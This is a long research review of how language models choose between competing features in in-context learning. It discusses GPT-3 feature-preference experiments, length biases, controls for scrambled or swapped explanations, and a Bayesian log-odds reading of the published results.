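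The paper recommends using explanations or disambiguating examples with models that lack instruction tuning, since instructions did little for davinci. With text-davinci-002, all the interventions could work. The paper also concludes that models are hard to steer towards features unrelated to meaning, such as length and overlap, under all conditions. The results for overlap support this, but the 96.4% for length in comments does not.

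In some cases, a hint in the prompt had more effect than unambiguous examples. A standard supervised learner would use those examples to rule out the wrong feature, but GPT-3 often failed to. The researchers concluded that this fits the theory that in-context learning works partly by recognising a familiar task rather than by learning the relation between texts and labels from scratch.

The study covers two versions of GPT-3, four classification tasks with two labels each, and features the researchers picked by hand. Si and colleagues acknowledge that other models might respond differently to the same interventions. They also had no explanation for how the preferences arose in pretraining.

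### AmbiBench: naming the feature or withholding it

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) tested some of the same models with simpler texts and a tighter control for instructions. Its benchmark, AmbiBench, uses sentences generated from templates, such as "The duck is in the canyon." Each sentence has two features that could determine its label. In this example, they are whether the subject is a human or an animal and whether the location is indoors or outdoors. The benchmark has six features in three fixed pairs.

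In the first experiment, the prompt has two demonstrations that fit both features, followed by a test sentence on which the features disagree:

```
Output 'X' if the sentence contains a reference to an outdoor location and 'Y' otherwise.
The hawk is in the canyon. >X
The director is in the museum. >Y
The hiker is in the meadow. >
```

The uninformative version of this instruction replaces the feature's name with "[category withheld]" but keeps the format and the two letters, so comparing the two versions isolates the effect of naming the feature. Si and colleagues' baseline has no instruction, so adding one both names the feature and describes the task format.

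With the uninformative instruction, people and many of the models scored about 50%. With the informative one, people scored perfectly on five of the six features. The models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came close, but all the others did relatively poorly, including davinci and the 178-billion-weight Jurassic-1 Jumbo. Tamkin and colleagues used 720 prompts for each kind of instruction and each model, and gave each human participant only one prompt. The results agree with the GPT-3 averages above, where instructions helped text-davinci-002 but not davinci.

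In a second experiment, the prompt did not name the feature but included up to 20 labelled examples in which the two features varied independently. Text-davinci-002 did significantly better than the human participants, but fell well short of an ideal learner that answers perfectly as soon as the examples identify the feature. This model could therefore learn from disambiguating examples when the features were simple and it favoured neither as strongly as it favoured sentiment.

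Tamkin and colleagues also found a possible reason for the gap between the two GPT-3 models. They fine-tuned davinci on 272 prompts from four of the tasks, with both features varying in each prompt, and it then matched text-davinci-002 on the two remaining tasks. Fine-tuning on prompts where only one feature varied brought no improvement. The human feedback data used to train text-davinci-002 may have included similarly ambiguous prompts, but OpenAI did not release the data.

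The models often couldn't name the features they followed. After the 20 examples, the researchers asked text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 what the withheld category was. The models sometimes answered correctly for religious leaders and proper nouns but struggled with the other four features, even though they labelled the sentences well. The test was small, with 10 or 20 answers per feature.

### Length and planted shortcuts

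GPT-3 almost never followed length over sentiment without an intervention, but later work found that length can still affect in-context learning. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (Schoch and Ji, 2025) tested five models with 2.7 to 8 billion weights, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on seven two-label datasets. The demonstrations were the eight longest texts from one class and the eight shortest from the other. On the sentiment dataset SST-2, the long demonstrations averaged 60 words and the short ones 10, counting the question in the prompt.

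Schoch and Ji then tested the models on ordinary validation data, sorted into six groups by length. If a model had learned to use length, it should be less accurate on long texts from the class with short demonstrations, and on short texts from the other class. They found this pattern even though the prompts directly asked the intended question, such as whether a sentence was positive or negative. The bias generally appeared with about eight demonstrations and tended to grow with more. On HANS, an inference dataset designed to expose shortcuts, it persisted when the average lengths of the two classes differed by only two or three words. Among OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion weights, the bias did not consistently increase or decrease with model size.

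These results are compatible with GPT-3's preference for sentiment, because a model can label mainly by meaning and still make more mistakes when length suggests a different label. Schoch and Ji measured how much accuracy varied with length, while Si and colleagues measured which feature matched most of the model's labels when two features conflicted.

Deliberately planted features can have a larger effect. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) added the sentence "This is a shortcut" to demonstrations with one label and to test texts with the other. On SST-2, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 62.3% for OPT-13B and from 63.3% to 15.2% for GPT-2 large. When the sentence was in the demonstrations but not in the test texts, accuracy changed by only a few points, so its presence in the demonstrations alone didn't cause the drop. Some surface features of a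 review can therefore affect language models, even though punctuation and the word "food" had little or no effect on GPT-3. A whole out-of-place sentence may be much easier to detect than either of those.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Si and colleagues' experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. Researchers still cite the GPT-3 finding as evidence about feature preferences. For example, *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites it but credits it to a different 2023 paper, by Wei and colleagues.

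Several recent experiments share part of the design. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* compared ambiguous and unambiguous demonstrations in two Qwen models, including one with 235 billion weights, but the models had to complete facts rather than choose between two features of a text. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) has a more similar design. In one of its tasks, the examples might label a green cube "dax" and a yellow sphere "fep", and the test objects combine the colour of one with the shape of the other. This measures whether a model prefers colour or shape, but the experiment did not include anything like the templated explanations.

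Newer models still have preferences of this general kind. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) used pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and the meaningless labels "Baz" and "Rud". The correct label depended on which side of a straight line the pair fell in the grid of possible pairs. Llama 3 8B tended to answer as if the label depended on which number was larger, and this bias was still detectable after 200 examples of each class. Qwen3 8B and two Gemma 3 models showed similar biases, particularly with few examples.

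The order of the examples could also override the numbers entirely. When the two labels strictly alternated, Llama 3 8B gave every new pair the label that was next in turn. Confavreux and colleagues found little or no such effect with longer repeating patterns. A rerun of the GPT-3 experiment on a current model would therefore still need to shuffle its demonstrations randomly.

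## What a shift towards the named feature proves

When the explanations named length, text-davinci-002's labels matched length on 57.4% of the test reviews, up from 1.4% without explanations. The change to the prompt very probably caused that rise. But this doesn't prove that the model had started to use length, because several other changes in its behaviour would also have raised the percentage. Researchers can check most of these alternatives by adding one condition to the experiment.

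### What the score measures

Si and colleagues measured the effect of an explanation as the rise in h-accuracy over the baseline. For length in reviews, the rise was 56 percentage points. A model uses length if changing only a review's length would change the label the model gives it. H-accuracy measures only how often the labels match the feature, and they can match for other reasons.

Suppose the model labels a share p of the items by length or something correlated with it, a share s by sentiment, and the remaining share g by neither. The labels in g match length half the time because the test set is balanced, so the h2-accuracy is p + g/2. For a given accuracy A, the smallest possible p is 2A − 1, when s is zero.

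On toxic comments, text-davinci-002 reached 96.4% for length, so it must have labelled at least 93% of them by length or something close to it. For reviews, the 57.4% score implies a minimum of only 15%. A score of 50% or less implies no minimum above zero, even after a large rise.

### Scores near 50%

In the clearest case, punctuation, explanations raised the score from 0.9% to 49.5%, one of the largest effects in the study. The model may have labelled about half of the reviews by punctuation and half by sentiment. Or the explanations may have stopped it from using sentiment without leading it to use anything else.

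The score can't distinguish these possibilities, and a model that gave the same digit every time would also get 50%. Si and colleagues report 36 scores across both models for explanations that name an alternative feature. This problem could affect the eight that are within two points of 50%, five of which are davinci's.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gives an extreme example of constant answering. Liu gave six small base models eight demonstrations, all labelled "cat", then tested them on descriptions of dogs. Every model's accuracy was 12% or lower, compared with 51% to 86% when the demonstrations had balanced labels. Liu reported accuracy only for the dog descriptions because a model that always answers "cat" gets every cat description right, so averaging over both classes would have given a score of about 50% and hidden the failure.

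The balanced digits in the GPT-3 experiment make this exact failure less likely, but a model could still copy the repeated template. Liu also found that models could adopt the format of a two-word label such as "very positive" separately from its content. Similarly, a model could learn to write "The review ends with" without learning to check how the review ends.

Reporting accuracy separately for each value of the feature would reveal a model that always gives the same digit, but it wouldn't distinguish a model that guesses from one that sometimes uses punctuation and sometimes sentiment. A better check is to add test texts on which the two features agree, as they do in the demonstrations. A model that switches between the features will label nearly all of these texts correctly, while one that guesses or always gives the same digit will get half of them right.

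### The effect of adding any sentence at all

Models can change their answers after edits that shouldn't matter. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of cases. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning altered 14.1% of the answers, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the first result alone doesn't show that the model was sensitive to gender.

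They point out that every edit to a text changes its words as well as the property the researcher cares about, so they recommend comparing each edit with a harmless one of similar size. When they applied this standard to an earlier study of medical prompts, only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect of the patient's gender or the style of writing. The method can still detect real effects, since it confirmed a gender bias in a task about guessing people's occupations.

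Templated explanations are a very large edit. They add sixteen sentences to the prompt and lead the model to write another before its digit, while the baseline has none of this. Fortunately, Si and colleagues also ran explanations that named the default feature, which have the same format. The table gives the h2-accuracy, in per cent, for five cases in which the comparison is informative:

| Model and alternative feature | No explanation | Explanation names the default feature | Explanation names the alternative feature |
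|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, domain (inference) | 34.1 | 24.1 | 83.9 |
| text-davinci-002, question word | 20.3 | 13.9 | 60.6 |
| text-davinci-002, word overlap (inference) | 39.2 | 33.6 | 42.3 |
| davinci, "same as" in the question | 66.0 | 29.0 | 51.7 |
| davinci, word overlap (inference) | 69.5 | 55.5 | 50.0 |

The result for domain is convincing. Naming domain instead of entailment made a difference of 60 points, and the format was the same in both conditions, so the content of the sentences must have mattered.

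For davinci and "same as", the direction of the effect depends on the comparison. Explanations that named the phrase lowered the score by 14 points compared with the baseline, but the score was 23 points higher than with explanations that named the answer to the question. Much of the drop may therefore come from the explanation format rather than the feature named. For overlap, davinci agreed with the feature less often when the explanations named it than when they named entailment, so there is no sign that it followed them.

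Si and colleagues didn't steer the models towards sentiment, so this control is missing for reviews. A filler template that names neither feature, such as "The review has several words. Therefore, the answer is 1", would make the results for punctuation and review length easier to interpret.

### Correlated properties and copied demonstrations

Even when a high score depends on the content of the explanations, the model may be using a property related to the one they name. For example, the template for domain is about whether a review is "from IMDB movie reviews". A model could match it by relying on words such as "film" and "cast", without detecting anything about the website. This would be good enough for many purposes, but it would go wrong on a Yelp review of a cinema, and the difference would matter to a researcher who wanted to know what the model had learned.

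Some of the alternative features also overlap with each other. A question of the form "is x the same as y" begins with "is", so a model that labels questions by their first word will do well on the "same as" feature. If half of the other questions also began with "is" or "was", it would score about 75%, which is more than the 66.1% that text-davinci-002 scored with explanations that named "same as". Similarly, if every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the second sentence will tend to be shorter, so word overlap and relative length are probably correlated.

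To rule out a correlated property, a researcher needs test texts that have either that property or the named feature but not both, such as Yelp reviews of cinemas, or questions that begin with "is" but don't contain "same as". Editing existing texts would also work, as long as the researcher compares the edits with harmless rewording, for the reasons Yang and colleagues give.

A model might also copy the most similar demonstration without using the feature. The test review "Dull from start to finish" looks more like the short demonstrations than the long ones. If the model repeats the sentence and digit attached to a short demonstration, its label will match length even though it never judged the review's length.

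*From Copying to Composition* (2026) uses prompts designed to separate these two strategies. Each prompt defines made-up word endings for four feature values and shows three of the four possible combinations. The model has to produce the fourth for a new word. In one prompt, applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

A researcher could do something similar with reviews by cutting a long, unfavourable demonstration down to its first sentence and using that as the test item. The closest match in the prompt is the full review, which is labelled "0". Sentiment also gives "0", but length gives "1". If the model answers "1" on many such items, it is unlikely to be copying the label of the closest match.

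### When the model doesn't follow the explanation

Low scores can also have more than one explanation. The main alternative is that the model can't detect the feature, as Si and colleagues suspect for word overlap.

The other interventions are a partial check on whether the model can detect the feature. With explanations, text-davinci-002 labeled only 60.6% of questions by their question word, but with meaningful label words it labeled 99.9% that way. The model could evidently detect the question word, so the explanations must have fallen short for some other reason. None of the interventions provides such evidence for overlap.

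A direct check would remove the competing feature. To test length, all the demonstrations and test items could be unfavourable reviews, with short ones labelled "1" and long ones labelled "0". Sentiment would then not predict the label, so accuracy would mostly reflect how well the model can judge length.

That condition would also help explain why explanations that named length worked so much better on comments than on reviews. With the label words "short" and "long", the gap was only about seven points (79.7% against 72.3%), so the model could judge the length of many reviews. The much larger gap with explanations could come from the model's preference for sentiment, but the comments and reviews differ in more than the feature that competes with length. If the model reached about 96% on reviews that all had the same sentiment, those other differences would no longer plausibly explain the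 gap.

Evidence suggests that other models often have access to information about a text's length. Schoch and Ji found that length can bias in-context learning. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 200 examples so that it associated length with the label, and then reduced this bias with sixteen demonstrations of the opposite association. But being influenced by length is easier than deciding whether a text has more than 40 words, so these results don't replace a detection test on the same texts.

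### Two problems with the published wording

Two failures may come from the prompts. For negation in the inference task, the meanings that the published instruction gives the two digits are the reverse of those in the template. The label words agree with the template, because they replace "1" with "Negation? yes".

The scores of text-davinci-002 fit the idea that the demonstrations used the instruction's version, in which "1" meant "no negation". The template and the label words would then both have contradicted the demonstrations. The model's accuracy for negation was 63.4% with the instruction, but only 43.8% with the template and 33.8% with the label words, compared with a baseline of 34.7%. Alternatively, the demonstrations may have matched the template, and the model may have taken the name of the feature from the instruction but learned the digits from the demonstrations. The appendix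 could also contain a misprint.

When the feature is capitals in comments, the two published templates are identical, and text-davinci-002's score barely changed. Disambiguating demonstrations raised the score to 71.1%, so the model wasn't simply unable to detect capitals.

The tables don't show which wording the researchers used, but someone could check their public code. Until then, neither result is good evidence that a model ignored a clear explanation. If the prompts did contain the identical sentences, the capitals result is an accidental control. It suggests that naming a feature in every demonstration has very little effect unless the sentence also gives the feature's value. Anyone rerunning the experiment could include this condition on purpose.

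### Explanations as evidence for a rule

Suppose that an explanation passes these checks. There is still the matter of how strong its effect is, and percentage points can be misleading here. A common theory treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which the model starts with some preference between possible rules and updates it on the evidence in the prompt. With D for the demonstrations and e for the explanations, Bayes' rule gives:

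```
log [P(h2 | D, e) / P(h1 | D, e)]  =  log [P(h2) / P(h1)]
                                    + log [P(D | h2) / P(D | h1)]
                                    + log [P(e | h2, D) / P(e | h1, D)]
```

The left side is the log posterior odds, which is how strongly the model favours h2 over h1 after reading the prompt. The first term on the right is the log prior odds, which is the model's preference before reading it. The other two terms are log-likelihood ratios, each measuring how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the rule is h2 than if it is h1.

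Underspecified demonstrations are equally probable under both rules, so their log likelihood ratio is zero and they don't change the odds. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* gives an example in which a prompt pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, and the model must then answer for the USA. The answer could be the capital or the largest city, and adding more countries whose capital is also their largest city wouldn't help. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul would rule out capitals.

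An explanation can shift the odds between two rules even when the demonstrations don't, because a person is more likely to write about length if length is the rule. Suppose the explanation is 20 times more probable if the rule is length than if it is sentiment. The log odds of length then rise by ln 20, or about 3. If the model started with no preference, its probability for length rises from 50% to 95%. If it started at 1%, its probability rises to only 17%. Equally strong evidence therefore produces a shift of 45 percentage points in the first case and 16 in the second.

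### The GPT-3 results in log-odds

The published accuracies can be put on this scale by treating each h2-accuracy A as if it were the model's probability for h2, and calculating ln(A / (1 − A)). These are some of the results for text-davinci-002 with explanations:

| Feature | h2-accuracy before and after | Change in points | Log-odds before and after | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final punctuation, reviews | 0.9% → 49.5% | 48.6 | −4.70 → −0.02 | 4.7 |
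| Length, reviews | 1.4% → 57.4% | 56.0 | −4.25 → 0.30 | 4.6 |
| Length, comments | 54.1% → 96.4% | 42.3 | 0.16 → 3.29 | 3.1 |
| Domain, inference | 34.1% → 83.9% | 49.8 | −0.66 → 1.65 | 2.3 |
| Word overlap, inference | 39.2% → 42.3% | 3.1 | −0.44 → −0.31 | 0.13 |

Si and colleagues concluded that interventions are less effective at overcoming strong biases. On this scale, the pattern looks almost reversed, since the largest shifts are for reviews, where the bias towards sentiment was strongest. All five review features shifted by about 3.1 or more, while length was the only comment feature that shifted as far. The final scores for reviews were lower because the model started much further from the alternative features, not because the explanations moved it less. Overlap is the real example of resistance, because the model hardly moved despite having only a mild preference against it.

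But scores near 50% are an even bigger problem here, because a score of 50% is zero in log-odds. If explanations only make a model guess, the calculated shift will equal the size of its original bias, so the strongest biases will appear to shift the most. Guessing could account for all of the 4.7 shift for punctuation and 4.25 of the 4.6 shift for review length. It can't explain the shift for comment length, where the model started close to zero and moved well past it.

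Given the log-odds, the claim that strong biases resist steering could therefore still be true, but it depends on what happened in the cases that ended near 50%. We can't determine that from the published scores, but testing the model on texts where the features agree would help.

### Why the conversion is only a rough guide

Accuracy is the share of items a model labels correctly, while the Bayesian formula describes the probability the model assigns to a rule. If a model confidently labels some reviews by length and others by sentiment, an accuracy of 57% doesn't mean it assigns either rule a probability of 57%. Errors in detecting the feature also limit accuracy. A model that assigned the length rule a probability of 1 but misjudged the length of one review in ten would score 90%, so the log-odds calculated from its accuracy could not exceed 2.2.

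Small errors near 0% or 100% can change the shift a lot. The baseline for punctuation is about eleven labels out of 1,200, and with six the shift would have been 5.3 instead of 4.7. Recording the probability of each digit for every item would give a better measure. Yang and colleagues make a similar argument against counting changed answers, which misses a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85% because the answer stays the same.

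The models may also not follow Bayes' rule closely when they update their beliefs. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested models on forecasting questions, a game of 20 Questions and the classification of fictional proteins. The models generally violated Bayes' rule without step-by-step reasoning, but did far better when they could reason and run code. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models updated more consistently. Text-davinci-002 is an old model, and in this experiment it wrote only one short sentence before answering, so it may have updated poorly. But both studies measured the probabilities that models gave for explicit hypotheses, so they are only indirect evidence about how a model chooses between two rules for labelling reviews.

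Liu objects more directly, arguing that one result is inconsistent with Bayesian inference over familiar tasks. When the demonstrations had five different nonsense words as labels, four models gave the correct animal less than 0.2% probability and put 42% to 67% on the nonsense words. Liu's conclusion seems too strong, because someone who had seen only those five words as answers could reasonably infer that the next answer would be one of them.

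Explanations steered davinci much better than an instruction did, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. According to *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, copies of the same instruction add no independent evidence, because the author of the prompt chose the wording only once. By that reasoning, sixteen explanations that name length should count for little more than one instruction that names it. Putting the same instruction before every demonstration, without asking the model to write a sentence, would show whether repetition alone caused the difference.

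### A test of whether the effects add up

The Bayesian account predicts that the effects of two independent influences on a model will add in log-odds, whatever the starting point. Researchers can test this without knowing what the model believes. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested it with demonstrations and activation steering.

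Their main experiments used five sets of questions about personality and outlook. Three concerned psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two concerned moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say, and the demonstrations answered as a person with the relevant trait would. The researchers varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 128. They also added a vector to the model's activations, which pushed it towards or away from the trait, and varied the strength of the push. They then fitted this formula:

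```
log-odds of answering in character = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m
```

Here b is the model's starting preference, N is the number of demonstrations, and m is the steering strength. The researchers estimated a, b, γ and α separately for each model and set of questions. The exponent 1 − α lets each new demonstration add less than the one before.

The formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the models' actual probabilities for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. The correlation was 0.96 when the demonstrations gave financial sentences the wrong sentiment labels, and 0.87 for traits that the model already tended to express. The formula also predicted how many demonstrations each of the three smaller models would need before it was more likely than not to answer in character, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97.

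All of these are predictions for data that the researchers left out of the fitting, but they left out only a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time. They therefore tested the formula on gaps in a range that the fitting data mostly covered, and never on a new kind of evidence. They also fitted averages over 100 random prompts, and report that the formula describes averages better than individual responses. Many of those averages were close to 100%, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

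The formula worked only for moderate steering. When the steering was too strong, the probability of answering in character moved towards 50%, even after many demonstrations. This is a reason for caution about the GPT-3 results, because strong steering moved this model towards 50% by disrupting it, not by changing which answer it favoured.

Bigelow and colleagues' results make it more plausible that an explanation would add a roughly constant amount to the log-odds, but they don't establish it, because the study didn't test explanations in the prompt, underspecified demonstrations or competing features of a text. A direct test would keep the reviews and templates the same and vary the model's starting preference, for example by including zero, two, four or eight disambiguating demonstrations. It would then measure how much adding the explanations shifts the log-odds each time. If the shift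 stayed about the same, the additive account would hold for explanations too, and a strong bias would only change the model's starting log-odds. If the shift shrank as the bias grew, Si and colleagues would be right that strong biases weaken the effect of an explanation.

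## Experiments that scramble, swap or remove the explanations

To separate the effect of a template's meaning from the effect of the added text, Si and colleagues could only compare templates that named different features. Other researchers have deliberately damaged explanations, for example by scrambling the words or attaching explanations to the wrong demonstrations, to see whether the benefit disappears. Most measured accuracy on tasks with a correct answer, so their results don't apply directly to a model's choice between two features.

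### Forty tasks with matched controls

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for this work in *Can language models learn from explanations in context?* They wrote explanations for example questions from 40 difficult tasks and tested language models with 1 billion to 280 billion parameters. Each explanation came after the answer to its example question, so any benefit had to come from the explanations in the prompt.

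They compared the real explanations with three kinds of control:

- The same words in a scrambled order, which keeps the length and vocabulary.
- A true and relevant statement that doesn't explain the answer, which also keeps the grammar.
- The explanation of a different example in the prompt, which keeps all the text but breaks the link between each example and its explanation.

If explanations helped only by making the prompt longer or adding relevant vocabulary, the controls should have helped as much.

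Lampinen and colleagues' results were not independent, because thousands of answers came from the same 40 tasks and many shared a prompt or a model. A simple average would have made the effects look more certain than they were, so they used multilevel regression, which estimates the effect of an explanation while allowing each task, prompt and model to have its own baseline. The GPT-3 experiment similarly has many test items but few sets of demonstrations.

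Explanations improved the largest model's performance and outperformed the matched controls. The benefit was much larger when the researchers tuned the explanations by hand on a small validation set. Smaller models did not benefit. The link between an example and its explanation therefore mattered, at least for a large model on difficult tasks. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, summarise the same work as finding that whether the instructions described the task at all did not affect the models' performance.

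### Prompts whose content hardly mattered

Webson and Pavlick had found something similar. They wrote more than 30 templates for natural language inference. Instructive templates asked the right question, such as whether the first sentence justified the second. Misleading ones asked, for example, whether the text was sports news, and irrelevant ones inserted an unrelated remark, such as one about boiling bonito flakes for too long. They fine-tuned most of the models on a few examples, but tested GPT-3 with 16 demonstrations in the prompt. GPT-3's accuracy was nearly the same with all three types of template, and was much lower only with templates that added no text.

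This looks like strong evidence that extra text matters more than its meaning. One exception was T0++, a model trained on a particularly wide range of prompted datasets, which distinguished between all the categories of template when it had no demonstrations. The choice of label words also affected the models much more than the template did.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six language models, each with two methods of prediction, on up to 26 datasets. Replacing the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the input texts with sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the cases they tested. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The demonstrations seemed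 to help mainly by showing the model what kinds of text and answer to expect.

*Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) later found limits to this. When demonstrations were chosen to resemble the test item, random labels clearly lowered performance on almost all the datasets.

In both of the earlier studies, a model could find the correct rule without the part of the prompt that the researchers had damaged, because a familiar dataset and a label such as "positive" largely identify the task. The GPT-3 experiment removes most of these clues, so a model that doesn't use the explanations would not be expected to switch from sentiment to length. A misleading template can be harmless when the model can already identify the task, but still determine its answers when it can't.

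Some explanations seem to work as filler. *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction* (2023) attributes the benefit of explanations in its task to the extra context they provide, because randomly corrupted explanations also helped. The paper proposes replacing them with four meaningless tokens whose values the model learns in training. But this replacement depends on training, which can give the tokens whatever function is useful, and in-context learning has no training step.

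### Damaged explanations in the same GPT-3 models

Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, tested both of the models that Si and colleagues used. They asked directly whether models follow the steps in an explanation or whether any explanation acts as a trigger that makes them fill in a pattern. One of their tasks was to join the last letters of two words. A correct explanation for "Bill Gates" gives the letters "l" and "s" and the answer "ls", while a wrong one gives "y" and "e" and the answer "ye". The other tasks were to track whether a coin was heads up and to solve school mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with davinci first and text-davinci-002 second:

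| Explanations in the demonstrations | Last letters | Coin flips | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 / 16.0 | 83.0 / 99.0 | 7.5 / 26.5 |
| Correct | 59.0 / 100 | 89.5 / 100 | 26.0 / 57.5 |
| Wrong intermediate values | 53.0 / 99.5 | 86.0 / 100 | 17.0 / 16.5 |
| Taken from other examples | 25.0 / 13.0 | 54.5 / 69.0 | 3.0 / 34.5 |
| Correct values without sentences | 15.0 / 100 | 86.0 / 100 | 19.5 / 45.5 |

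On the last-letter task, text-davinci-002 scored 99.5% after demonstrations with the wrong letters. It evidently copied the procedure of naming each letter and then joining them, but took the letters from the question. The same model did badly when the explanations came from other examples, so not just any explanation was enough. In mathematics, demonstrations with wrong values lowered its accuracy to 16.5%, ten points below its score with no explanations.

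Ye and colleagues conclude that models generally follow explanations, because damaging the explanations usually lowered accuracy. The last-letter result suggests more specifically that a capable model can follow the form of an explanation while correcting its contents. Similarly, if the demonstrations in a template about length called short reviews long, text-davinci-002 might still describe the test review correctly, because it can read the review. Measuring only the accuracy of the digit wouldn't reveal this.

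Removing the connecting sentences cut davinci's accuracy on the last-letter task from 59% to 15%, while text-davinci-002 still got every answer right. This difference is a reason to test scrambled templates on each model separately.

### Explanations attached to the wrong examples

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, repeated this kind of test on newer models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B), with six demonstrations in each prompt. Their six benchmarks cover commonsense questions (ECQA), inference (e-SNLI), sarcasm, Boolean expressions, causal judgement and school mathematics (GSM8K). The explanations came from people, the model under test, or an outside model (GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini).

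In one condition, the researchers kept the questions and answers the same but gave each demonstration a random explanation from the same dataset. In another, they took the explanations from a different dataset, so a commonsense question might come with an explanation about entailment. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to prompts with matching explanations, in percentage points averaged over the four models.

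| Benchmark | Own explanations, swapped | GPT-4o-mini's, swapped | o3-mini's, swapped | From another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | −6.2 | −12.4 | −0.2 | −8.1 |
| Inference | −5.3 | −16.2 | −12.8 | −11.3 |
| Sarcasm | +6.3 | −3.3 | −6.1 | −10.1 |
| Boolean expressions | −9.8 | −18.1 | −7.0 | −9.0 |
| Causal judgement | −5.4 | −8.6 | −7.4 | −2.9 |
| Mathematics | −2.2 | −2.3 | −4.8 | −3.5 |
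| Average | −3.8 | −10.2 | −6.4 | −7.5 |

Only two of the benchmarks have human explanations. Swapping these cost 10.6 points in inference and changed almost nothing on the commonsense questions.

Accuracy usually fell when the explanations no longer matched, so the matching helped, but the models could still answer many questions without it. Dhaini and colleagues call this pattern "partial robustness".

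That doesn't settle how much of the original benefit came from meaning, because the table compares mismatched explanations with matching ones and not with none at all. The paper's other results allow a rough comparison. For each benchmark, these are the scores with the source of explanations that did best when matched:

| Benchmark and source | No explanations | Matched | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
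| Sarcasm, o3-mini | 58.7 | 81.6 | 75.5 |
| Boolean expressions, GPT-4o-mini | 67.1 | 92.6 | 74.5 |
| Mathematics, own | 72.4 | 76.3 | 74.1 |
| Commonsense, human | 79.1 | 77.4 | 77.6 |
| Inference, human | 72.4 | 76.2 | 65.6 |
| Causal judgement, o3-mini | 61.9 | 63.4 | 56.0 |

On sarcasm, swapped explanations kept nearly three-quarters of the gain. When asked to reason step by step without any demonstrations, the models scored 75.2%, almost the same as with swapped explanations. Most of the gain could therefore have come from reasoning before answering. On inference and causal judgement, swapped explanations were worse than none, so the models did not simply ignore them.

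The comparison is rough because the prompts without explanations used randomly chosen demonstrations, while the others used demonstrations selected by a measure of faithfulness. The benchmarks are also small, with 168 to 310 questions each. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but those for sarcasm and Boolean expressions are too large to dismiss for these reasons.

### Strong models and worked examples in mathematics

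Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, give the strongest evidence that explanations in demonstrations can be redundant. They tested models such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 on two mathematics benchmarks, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Every prompt asked the model to reason step by step. The worked examples seemed to help at first, largely because the scoring program took the last number in the output as the answer and often missed answers in the requested box. Once the scoring was corrected, prompts without examples usually did as well or better.

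The researchers then damaged the worked examples by replacing half the tokens with "XXX", shuffling the words or replacing every word. In most settings, accuracy hardly changed, especially for Qwen2.5 72B. Older or weaker models, including Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, benefited from intact examples.

Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that strong models tend to ignore the examples seems overstated, given their own error counts. On one benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B got 91 problems wrong both with eight examples and with none, another 92 only without examples, and another 91 only with them. The examples affected many individual answers, but the changes almost cancelled out in the average.

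This partly reverses the 2022 finding by Lampinen and colleagues that only large models benefited from explanations. Smaller models apparently couldn't use them then, but by 2025 strong models often no longer needed them for mathematics, perhaps because their training had included many worked solutions. Dhaini and colleagues also report larger relative gains in their smaller models.

The result probably doesn't carry over to a classification task with an unstated rule. A capable model can solve a mathematics problem without examples because the problem specifies what to find. Given "Dull from start to finish. Label:", even a capable model needs the rest of the prompt to work out what the label records and which digit stands for which class. It could still ignore the explanations and label by sentiment, since the demonstrations permit that. But if its labels clearly follow length when the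 template names length, and sentiment otherwise, it can't have ignored the template.

Classification tasks with a familiar rule are more like mathematics. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) tested GPT-4o on Adversarial NLI, three sets of inference questions that people wrote to mislead models. Averaged over the three sets, accuracy was 64.4% with plain demonstrations and 68.2% with an explanation in each demonstration. Leaving out the explanations and asking the model to think step by step gave 68.8%, so the supplied explanations had no advantage over reasoning that GPT-4o produced itself.

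Explanations helped more when they demonstrated something the model didn't do by itself. When each demonstration included an argument for every possible label, accuracy rose to 70.9%. Asking for such arguments without demonstrating them gave only 68.5%, and the model often failed to provide them. Templates are closer to this case, because the explanation requires a judgement, such as counting words, that the model would not otherwise make before labelling a review.

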